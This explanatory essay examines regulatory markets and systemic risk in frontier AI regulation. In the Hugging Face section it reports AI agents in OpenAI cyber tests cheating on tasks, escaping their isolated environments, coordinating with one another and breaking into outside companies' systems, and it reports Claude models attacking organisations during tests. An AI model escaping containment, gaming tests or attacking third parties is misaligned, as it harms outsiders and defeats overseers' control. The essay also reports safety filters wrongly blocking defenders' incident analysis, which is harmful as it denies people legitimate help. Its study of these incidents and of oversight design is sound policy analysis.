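# Collective and Systemic Risks from Frontier AI and the Case for Regulatory Markets

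## The proposal: competing private regulators licensed by government

In a regulatory market, the government decides what results companies in an industry must achieve and licenses several private organisations to hold them to those results. Every company must buy oversight from one of these organisations. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, want governments to build such markets for artificial intelligence. They set out the idea in a December 2019 draft, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), and published the developed version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. The scheme would regulate both Anthropic and OpenAI, where Clark worked at the time of the draft.

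Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers write a learning algorithm that builds the model from enormous quantities of data, rather than writing the model's rules themselves. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why these models are hard to regulate. Nobody can yet say why a model behaves as it does, or predict what a larger one will be able to do. Each model has almost unlimited uses, so its makers cannot test them all. Companies also keep their methods secret, whereas a regulator can check a car's safety by buying one and crash-testing it.

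Scientists disagree about whether governments should oversee these models at all. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton hold that AI threatens human existence and that governments should act at once. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks these fears are ridiculous and expects regulation to stifle innovation. Hadfield adds that many of the people who could answer the open questions work at AI companies and are bound to secrecy. The political divide is just as clear. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), heads of AI companies met President Trump in Washington in late September 2026 to endorse self-regulation, while Governor Gavin Newsom of California was considering new AI laws.

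### What governments and industry each lack

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have a technical deficit because officials cannot state in operational terms what a safe AI system must do. By contrast, Canadian toy regulations set an operational standard for flammability. A soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for a "robust" or "explainable" model, and "fair" has several statistical definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to identify and reduce risks but does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

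Governments hope that private standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), will fill in the detail. Hadfield and Clark call the second shortcoming a democratic deficit, in which private bodies that voters cannot hold to account make political choices. Most of the industry experts who draft the standards work for the companies that will adopt them. The public must also pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, and had to agree not to share them with anyone.

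They do not object to private standards as such. A private institute drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, after repeated explosions on riverboats. These standards needed little democratic supervision because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how much discrimination to tolerate in an automated hiring decision, or how much danger to accept for faster innovation.

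The technical deficit may be smaller than this argument suggests. China's standards authority already requires generative models to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those they should answer. Hadfield and Clark, who report these figures, note that the effect on the models' quality and cost is unknown. A government can therefore write a precise rule, but it is much harder to know whether the rule achieves what the government wanted. Refusal rates on test questions are weak evidence that a determined expert could not get dangerous help from the same model.

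### The actors, the money and the licence

In this scheme, AI companies are the "targets" of regulation. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, sell them oversight, and the government regulates these private regulators.

Companies pay for the oversight itself through fees, under a contract with the private regulator of their choice. A private regulator can also raise capital from investors or donors. The government pays to license and audit the regulators, and Hadfield and Clark warn that this budget has to be substantial. A private regulator's authority comes from its contract with the company and from the state's permission to impose requirements and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark also mention powers to order audits and to revoke a company's permission to operate. In one of their examples, a private regulator of self-driving cars might demand the data that the vehicles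 produce and use its own machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

To get a licence, a private regulator must convince the government that its methods achieve the outcome the government has set. That outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Officials keep auditing the regulator after granting the licence, and they can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

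Companies compare private regulators on cost and efficiency and can switch between them. Hadfield and Clark insist that regulators must not compete on outcomes. If they did, companies would choose whichever regulator demanded the least, and safety would fall to the level that regulator accepted. A common minimum prevents this, so regulators have to win customers by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to reach the same result. The common minimum also makes safety depend heavily on where the government sets it, since no company gains anything under the scheme by paying for more.

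The proposal's main argument for competition is that the tools for checking AI do not exist yet and somebody has to invent them. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that only 2 percent of AI research concerns safety. According to the proposal, public employees have little incentive to take the financial risks that invention requires, whereas a guaranteed market would attract investors and draw safety researchers out of the AI companies into firms of their own. AI companies already hire outside testers, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, but the companies' own managers still decide what counts as a good enough result.

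American finance already has a similar arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves those rules and supervises FINRA. But FINRA has a monopoly, whereas Hadfield wants several licensed regulators in each field, partly because a government can credibly threaten to close one only if the others can take over its customers.

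Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could more easily oversee five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. This advantage largely disappears for frontier AI, because only a few companies build frontier models. Hadfield and Clark also concede that a field with two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators, each of which needs more than one customer.

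Private regulators might have a larger market if several countries license them. In one illustration, seven private regulators check facial recognition software by three different methods. Canada accepts all seven, Japan accepts regulators 1 to 6 and the United Arab Emirates accepts regulators 4 to 7. A company that hires only regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, and each country keeps its own targets. However, all three governments then depend on the same regulator's tests.

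### One company's path through the scheme

Hadfield and Clark sketch how the scheme would work for one danger, that a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which deliberately attacks models to find out what harm they can do. An expert group judges the firms that apply for licences. It starts without a numerical threshold and asks whether a firm's methods justify high confidence that a model will withstand the best available attempts to extract help with known toxins. The group adds firmer criteria as it learns.

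Suppose the group licenses three firms. Arden compares their fees, their speed and how much of its engineers' time each would take, and signs with one. The firm's testers attack the model for several weeks and find a series of prompts that produces usable instructions for one toxin. They tell Arden to fix the fault before release. If Arden complies, it is in good standing with its regulator and therefore, under the rule Hadfield proposes, with the government. If Arden releases the model anyway, the regulator can fine it and withdraw its good standing, and government penalties follow.

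Arden could also move to a second regulator known for being lenient. This is allowed because the freedom to switch keeps fees down. To guard against lax regulation, officials audit the regulators. They might test some of the models the second regulator has passed by attacking them, and if the attacks succeed, they can suspend its licence. The regulator then loses all its customers at once, and Arden has to find a stricter one or face penalties of its own.

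Officials will find it harder to judge a regulator that is meant to prevent biological attacks than one that oversees self-driving cars, where they can count accidents. They cannot wait for a trend in biological attacks, so they have to base licensing decisions on what experts believe about attacks that have not happened.

Existing laws adopt parts of this design, but the American, British, European and Chinese rules that Hadfield and Clark survey do not create the full scheme. California's two audit laws of September 2026 do not create it either. They regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

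### When oversight is worth its cost

Oversight slows companies down, and if their products are useful, people lose some of the benefits. The usual measure for weighing that loss against safety is welfare, the total benefits minus losses across everyone counted. Suppose a careful developer produces benefits worth 100 and runs no risk. A careless one works four times as fast and produces 400, with a 50 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out all of it. The value of a rule that forces developers to be careful then depends on whose benefits and losses are counted.

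- **Counting only those who share the benefits:** carelessness is worth 0.5 × 400 = 200 on average and care is worth 100, so the rule lowers welfare by 100.
- **Counting outsiders as well, who would lose 300 in a disaster:** carelessness is worth 200 − 0.5 × 300 = 50 and care is still worth 100, so the rule raises welfare by 50.

If no outsiders are harmed, the rule is overregulation because it slows firms down where society would gain more from speed than it would lose from risk. The figures are invented, and a real government would have to guess both the odds and the size of the loss. But the example shows that the same rule, applied to the same companies, can be a mistake or an improvement depending on who is harmed.

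Regulation also depends on careful inspection, but a private regulator that lives on fees from the companies it inspects has a reason to inspect them lightly. The threat of losing its licence discourages this, provided that the government finds out. *Both eyes open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, uses a formal model of companies racing to develop AI to study a further remedy, in which the government also pays private regulators to reward careful checking. A "bounty" incentive pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct, so a regulator whose customers all behave well earns nothing from it. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator except those that have missed unsafe conduct. The paper finds that bounties destabilise the market and that vigilant incentives can sustain it.

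Even with good design, governments must still decide how much checking to pay for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han advise against very generous incentives because these risk overregulation, but they make an exception for large externalities, meaning harm to outsiders that firms do not expect to pay for. A disaster at one AI company might also ruin its competitors, which did nothing to cause it. Do losses that spread beyond the firm that caused them strengthen or weaken the case for a regulatory market?

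## Who bears the loss when frontier AI causes a disaster

Who bears the loss depends on how it spreads. A disaster at one developer can ruin its competitors, hurt members of the public, or recur in every business that uses the same model. Each of these cases needs its own definition, as does the simplest one, in which the loss does not spread.

The basic model in *Both eyes open* assumes that every AI disaster causes a confined loss, which falls entirely on the firm that caused it. The careless firm loses the benefits of its breakthrough, and its competitors carry on as before. The paper later relaxes this assumption because it is probably unrealistic.

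A collective risk is the risk that one firm causes a disaster whose losses fall on all firms in the market. An accident that damages just one competitor does not count. *Both eyes open* describes two ways a disaster could hurt every firm. It might provoke a government backlash and an "AI winter", a long slump in investment and interest. Or it might be so destructive that it endangers every company's staff and property.

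An externality here is harm that frontier AI developers do not expect to pay for and that falls on people outside those firms. Economists often use the word more broadly, for any cost that falls on someone else, including a competitor. The narrower meaning separates harm to rival developers from harm to everyone else, including businesses that use AI models and businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

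Expectations matter because a firm decides how careful to be before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, outsiders would lose 300 in a disaster. If the developer expects a court to make it pay them 100, the externality is 200. A developer that expects to pay the government a fine of 300 has as much reason to avoid the disaster as one that expects to pay the victims 300, although the victims get nothing from the fine.

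Correlated failure means that several systems, firms or regulators fail together because they share a cause. Suppose two models each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the models can fail only through a component they share, they always fail together, and the chance is 10 percent. Each model's own chance of failure is still 10 percent, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference.

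Collective risk is the risk of a disaster that hurts every firm, even if only one thing fails. It differs from correlated failure, in which several things go wrong and the losses may fall on anyone.

A collective disaster is defined by who is hurt, an externality by who pays, and correlated failure by how many failures share a cause. One event can involve all three. "Systemic risk" is a convenient umbrella term for collective risk, large externalities and correlated failure, although banking law and the EU's AI Act define it differently.

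### Five hard cases

| Event | Who is hurt | Who pays | Failures that share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of its model ruins one developer | The developer and its investors | The developer | One |
| An accident at one developer brings a government crackdown on all | Every developer | Each developer bears its own losses | One |
| A catastrophe kills AI companies' employees and the public alike | Everyone | Nobody could pay in full | One |
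| A model spreads misinformation at no cost to its developer | The public | The public | One or many |
| A model that thousands of businesses use has a flaw | The businesses and their customers | Depends on contracts and courts | Thousands |

A leak that bankrupts a frontier AI developer could also impose an externality, because criminals could use the leaked model and the developer could not compensate their victims. The developer's competitors, meanwhile, may gain from its collapse.

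If an accident with frontier AI led to a government crackdown on the industry, the accident itself might do little damage. Most of the firms' losses would come from the government's response, so their size would depend on politics as much as on the accident. If officials punished only the firm at fault, its competitors would lose nothing and the loss would not be collective. A crackdown might also protect the public, in which case society would lose less than the firms.

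A disaster caused by frontier AI combines collective risk with an externality. Courts could not remove the externality, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Without insurance, a developer worth 400 that causes 10,000 in harm can pay for at most 4 percent of it.

Misinformation may hurt millions of people slightly, and few of them would have reason to sue. *Both eyes open* cites misinformation and disruption of critical infrastructure as examples of harm that AI companies are unlikely to count among their own costs. If developers lose nothing in a disaster, a calculation that includes only their losses will omit it.

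When a developer releases a flawed model, that one mistake causes simultaneous failures at all the businesses that rely on the model. Competing developers may benefit, since those businesses need a replacement. A huge correlated failure can therefore occur without collective risk. It need not involve an externality either, if the developer's contracts require it to cover the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

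An incident in July 2026 was far less harmful than a catastrophe, but it shows how one event can cause several kinds of loss. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Although they were supposed to stay inside isolated computers, they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause.

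Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder gained access to some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It gave no figure for the cost, and when it published the account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. Users bore a small part of the burden, since the company advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

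Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of companies other than Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one of their targets was an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

OpenAI's own loss was mainly delay. It postponed training runs for its frontier models and quarantined the research model most responsible for the attack, a model it had never intended to release. It also had to strengthen its security and use more computing power for monitoring. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

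Hugging Face is not racing to build frontier models, so its loss was harm to an outsider. Whether it was also an externality depends on what OpenAI expected to pay when it ran the tests. Axios reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that the managers who handled an earlier incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and that testing resumed. If OpenAI did not foresee the harm, it could not have planned to pay for it, so the loss was probably an externality at the time, even if OpenAI later compensates Hugging Face in full.

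OpenAI describes such incidents as dangerous actions that no human directed. Andrew Ferguson disagrees. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States and is now investigating OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), he maintains that the records show AI systems following instructions, and he wants companies to answer for the harm their products do. If courts take Ferguson's side, developers will expect to pay for more of the harm they cause, and the externality will shrink.

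### Consequences for other developers

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned prospective investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt it by bringing a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the warning. The warning clearly describes a collective risk that the firm itself faces, but it does not show that a backlash is likely, because companies about to go public commonly list a great many risks, as an expert on share offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

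American officials are investigating the industry as a whole, but the attack on Hugging Face may not be the reason. On 30 September the FTC confirmed an inquiry into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had harmed consumers. The agency took early steps before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, according to an unnamed person with knowledge of the inquiry, cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Infobae, drawing on Reuters, instead traces the inquiry to a series of incidents that came to light from July onwards. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports only that the inquiry opened "this summer", which fits both accounts.

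The FTC's inquiry now covers incidents of this kind. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. Infobae reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against either developer by early November. Anthropic still expects the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

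These costs do not show that OpenAI's accident hurt Anthropic, because Anthropic has had accidents of its own. Its Claude model gained access to the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A developer with a clean record would be a better test of whether one firm's failure hurts the others. The testing nonprofit METR is the closest to a blameless party in the FTC's inquiry, since its role was to help both companies analyse their incidents.

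A presidential task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies, including those that have had no accident, to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The order falls far short of the sweeping regulation in Anthropic's warning. The companies' September meeting with President Trump produced a voluntary pledge, and The Indian Express reports no movement towards new rules.

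### When many businesses share one model

A crackdown spreads the losses from one failure across many firms. Firms that share a model also face a different risk, because one cause can produce many failures. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same model, or on close copies of it, "algorithmic monoculture". The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

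*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two ways monoculture can arise. Hundreds of applications may rely on one model, so that a bias in it affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Organisations may also use different models that behave alike because they have similar training data or designs. For example, if financial firms' models all react to bad news by selling, they can deepen a market fall.

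Shared software can severely harm individuals even when it doesn't raise the average error rate. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which uses software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified people. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. The applicant can expect one wrongful rejection on average in both cases.

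Real models do not agree perfectly, so the size of the danger depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving many models the same questions and checking whether pairs of models are wrong together more often than chance would predict. Hacker and colleagues base their argument on the mechanism, not on such measurements.

Several commercial AI products failed Hugging Face in the same way while it was investigating the attack. Its staff wanted AI to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on the company's own computers. Hugging Face does not name the commercial products, so its account shows that such shared failures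 happen but not how common they are. The case also suggests that a government could make these failures more widespread if it required every developer to adopt the same safety filter.

The attacking agents' behaviour also had a shared cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the test's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks were therefore much more likely to take part in the unauthorised exchanges. The agents also shared discoveries, so testing one agent alone would have missed part of the danger.

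Different developers may also share a weakness, though this is harder to establish. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that a trick that defeats the safeguards on one company's system may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review can respond. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this argument, since both companies lost control of models during tests. But Anthropic made its disclosure after OpenAI's, and developers may have searched their records more thoroughly once one of them had admitted a problem. The reports could therefore have come close together even if the failures had separate causes. Private regulators could also fail together if they all relied on the same tests.

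### Systemic risk in banking and in the EU's AI Act

Financial regulators worried about linked failures long before AI companies did. Kaufman and Scott, in a widely cited definition quoted by Hacker and colleagues, describe systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. In the bank runs of the 1930s, for example, local bank failures set off failures across the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz put more emphasis on how losses pass from one institution or market to the next. By these definitions, the collapse of a large bank is not systemic if nobody else depends on that bank.

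Capital requirements and stress tests can make a single bank safer, but after the 2008 crisis regulators also added rules for dangers that build up across many banks at once. Mehta thinks AI governance has yet to take this step, because most of it still deals with one model or release at a time.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely among the businesses that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

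Hacker and colleagues argue that this definition confuses systemic risk with the most capable models. They conclude, reluctantly, that a risk counts under the Act only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. Even a very high risk does not qualify if it is just as high in older models. Yet image generators well behind the frontier have already produced sexualised fake pictures of real people on a large scale. A model can also lose its classification when a more powerful one appears, even though it is as dangerous and as widely used as before.

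The same critics accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate only some developers, such as sparing small companies or drawing a clear line. They want the Act to state this as a choice about whom to regulate, separate from its definition of risk. That would be an improvement. Capability is a sensible guide to the danger of biological weapons if newer models give much more help to someone building one, but it is a poor guide to the harm from an old, biased model that thousands of employers use.

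The Act's definition does not follow the distinctions between losses. It includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not the developer would pay for it. It can cover a flaw that spreads from one advanced model to thousands of businesses, but it fits poorly when several ordinary models fail together.

The attack on Hugging Face is also an awkward case. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists cyberattacks as one of four specified systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But OpenAI kept the main model behind the attack for internal research, so no other businesses were building on it. Mehta observes that tools a company never intends to put on the market are largely outside any formal regime.

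The European Commission may test that boundary. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Newsit, said the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic might count as failures to assess risk, despite the Act's exemptions for research. They expected the Commission to open formal investigations in December 2026 or put off the decision until January. The Commission had so far sent the two companies only requests for information. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

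## Why firms left to themselves take too little care

A developer that causes a disaster rarely bears the whole loss itself, and the case for overseeing developers starts from that fact. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Safety costs a developer time or money.
2. Part of the loss from a disaster falls on others.
3. A firm deciding how careful to be weighs mainly its own part of the loss.
4. Courts cannot make the firm pay enough of the rest to change its decision.

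If all four conditions hold, firms take less care than society would choose. Oversight is then worthwhile only if inspectors can narrow that gap and the extra safety is worth more than the oversight costs.

### What safety costs a developer

Competition makes products safer when fixing a fault wins customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of "hallucinations", the falsehoods that language models present as fact. Customers notice them and avoid using unreliable models for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would take business from its competitors.

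Customers cannot tell whether a model has become slightly less likely to help a terrorist or to escape from a test, and most victims of a disaster caused by a model would not be customers. Preventing such disasters therefore wins a developer few sales, and it takes time. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He reports that OpenAI responded to this pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

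Another drawback of safety research is that the developer pays for all of it while competitors can copy the results. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, therefore expects developers to do too little of it. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey fits his argument but does not show that companies are to blame, because governments and universities might be neglecting it too.

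### The share of the loss that a firm counts

Suppose that N firms are competing and one of them causes a disaster. Each firm loses an amount L. People outside the firms lose E, and no firm expects to pay them anything. The total loss is NL + E, but the firm at fault loses only L. If it thinks only of itself, the share of the loss that it counts is

**L / (NL + E)**

If five firms each lose 10 and outsiders lose 150, the total loss is 200. Each firm counts only its own loss of 10, which is 5 percent of the total.

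Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. On average, it would save society as a whole 2, which is 1 percent of 200, and save the firm 0.1. If the measure costs the firm 1, society as a whole would gain from its adoption, but the firm would lose money. The same is true at any cost between 0.1 and 2.

Collective risk produces a gap even when outsiders lose nothing. E is then zero, so each firm counts L / NL, or 1/N, of the total loss. That share is 20 percent with five firms and 10 percent with ten. A worse disaster does not change the share, because it raises the competitors' losses along with the firm's own. When a loss is confined to the firm that causes it, the firm counts all of it. If that firm still takes too little care, the reason must lie elsewhere, for example in the race to reach the market first.

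Real firms do not follow the formula exactly. Managers may count more than the firm's own loss because they care about strangers' lives, or they may count less. Trout notes that managers usually hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors who watch quarterly results, which makes it hard to reward them for preventing a rare accident. He also thinks that founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident. Nobody knows L or E for a frontier AI disaster, so the 5 percent is only an illustration.

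### Why courts cannot make up the difference

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, could in principle close most of the gap. If the firm in the example expected to pay outsiders their full 150, it would count 160 of the 200, or 80 percent, leaving out only its competitors' losses.

But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects care. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Suppose the AI firm in the example owns 30. The disaster destroys 10 and leaves 20 for the victims, so the firm takes into account only 30 of the 200 in harm, or 15 percent, whatever the court orders.

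In Shavell's model, a firm takes too little care when its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. Let x be the amount the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm from an accident. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)H. A firm that must pay for every accident it causes, is indifferent to risk and has assets A, worth less than H, minimizes x + p(x)A instead, because it can lose no more than A. Each extra dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so it spends less on care than is best for society. A firm with very few assets spends nothing on care.

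A firm with limited assets may also take up an activity it should avoid altogether. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

The liability rule affects how much care a firm takes when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm, the firm has $30,000 in assets, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5,000. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any accident it causes, but this firm can lose at most $30,000. The precaution would therefore save it only $1,500 on average, so it doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so this firm takes the precaution, spending $2,000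 to avoid an expected liability of $3,000.

A negligence rule works this well only if courts know what proper care is, and judges would find proper care as hard to define for AI as officials do.

Whether today's developers are judgment proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout tested them against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money, provided that their investors did not take fright. Those figures date from 2025, and Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

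Even the richest developers might be unable to pay in full for a larger disaster that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause that much damage. He presents this as a personal fear and gives no supporting calculation.

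Trout doubts that limited assets are the industry's main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's basic model also leaves out future profits. A prosperous firm that would lose its future profits in a bankruptcy has more reason to be careful than its present assets suggest, but a startup that expects to fail unless it grows quickly has less.

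Liability would not cover some harms, however rich the developer was. A disaster could kill everyone entitled to sue, including their heirs, or destroy the courts where survivors would bring claims. A developer that expects to pay nothing in these cases has no financial reason to take the victims' losses into account, so liability is weakest where the losses are greatest. Even in less extreme cases, Trout thinks courts would struggle to trace the cause when many AI agents do harm together.

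Lawmakers can require firms to hold insurance, which makes them pay for some of the risk in advance. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this requirement tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful when insurers cannot.

### Whether fear of a shared disaster is enough

A critic of regulation would be partly right to reply that developers have every reason to restrain themselves, since a disaster might ruin them all. The formula gives a firm's share of the loss, but the firm's decision depends on the amount it stands to lose. If a disaster would cost each of five firms 1,000 and outsiders nothing, a measure that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 to the firm that adopts it. The firm will therefore pay 1 for it even without regulation.

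A firm will not pay 30 for the measure, even though it would save the five firms 50 between them. Fear therefore leads firms to take cheap precautions but not expensive ones that would benefit the industry as a whole, such as delay during a race.

A firm also controls only its own contribution to the danger, so its restraint leaves most of the risk in place if its four competitors carry on as before. A firm that believes it is more careful than the others may even speed up, because it thinks a disaster is more likely if a careless competitor takes the lead. Amodei similarly argues that if companies like his do not build the technology, authoritarian powers may get it instead.

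Amodei has a more hopeful reply, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to explain why to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Competitors can also adopt the safety discoveries Anthropic publishes. So although easy copying gives developers a reason to neglect safety research, it also helps the research spread.

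The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own experience, and he concedes that commercial competition also works against it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that a leading company pushes others to build more powerful models even as it sets them a good example. The mechanism works best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing risk reports. They can't tell whether a company ended a round of tests a week too early.

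### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulatory backlash damaged the profits of the whole American nuclear industry and slowed its growth. Operators realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, conducts research and gives operators report cards. It relies mostly on peer pressure but also has financial leverage, because operators must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation.

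The Price-Anderson Act governs who pays after a nuclear accident. Thomas says private insurers provide policies of up to $500 million and the government insures the next layer. Trout, however, says the government phased out its cover in favour of pooling more risk within the industry. Under such a pool, an accident at one plant also costs the other operators money.

Mutual inspection and pooled liability solve different parts of the problem. If a pool makes the five firms share the outsiders' loss of 150 equally, each firm pays 30 on top of the 10 it loses anyway. The table shows how much of the total loss of 200 the decision-maker counts.

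| Who decides | Outsiders bear their own loss | The five firms pay outsiders from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| The five firms together | 50 (25%) | 200 (100%) |

If the firms inspect one another but have no pool, they still ignore the outsiders' loss of 150. If they have a pool but no mutual inspection, each firm again bears only 1/N of the cost of its mistakes, and its competitors pay the rest. With both, firms take the full damage into account, at least until it exceeds what the pool can pay. The real Act falls short of this because its charges, Trout says, are essentially flat and so do not reward a careful operator.

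A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damning evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle out of court, and the case ended abruptly. Here the industry protected its reputation by keeping information from the public.

The nuclear operators restrained themselves under government pressure. The federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and according to research Trout cites, the constant threat of tougher regulation is crucial to keeping INPO effective. The operators also acted only after the 1979 meltdown had shown them what they could lose. They already had insurance before then, but it did not prevent the accident.

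Utilities also faced less competition than AI developers do. Most American utilities at the time sold electricity in their own territories, so a careful operator did not lose its customers to a careless one. An AI developer that delays a model by three months may well lose customers to a less careful rival.

### What AI developers did in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among the AI developers that belong to it. Thomas reports that its members include every major frontier developer except xAI. But membership is voluntary and the Forum has no legal authority over its members, so in 2026 restraint depended largely on what each company chose to do.

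Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever others did, but it dropped the pledge early in the year. In a statement that Thomas quotes, the company doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left Anthropic no choice, since the company could have kept its promise and accepted losing ground. A company that just wanted to move faster would also have good reason to blame its competitors. Even so, Anthropic said openly that its restraint depended on theirs.

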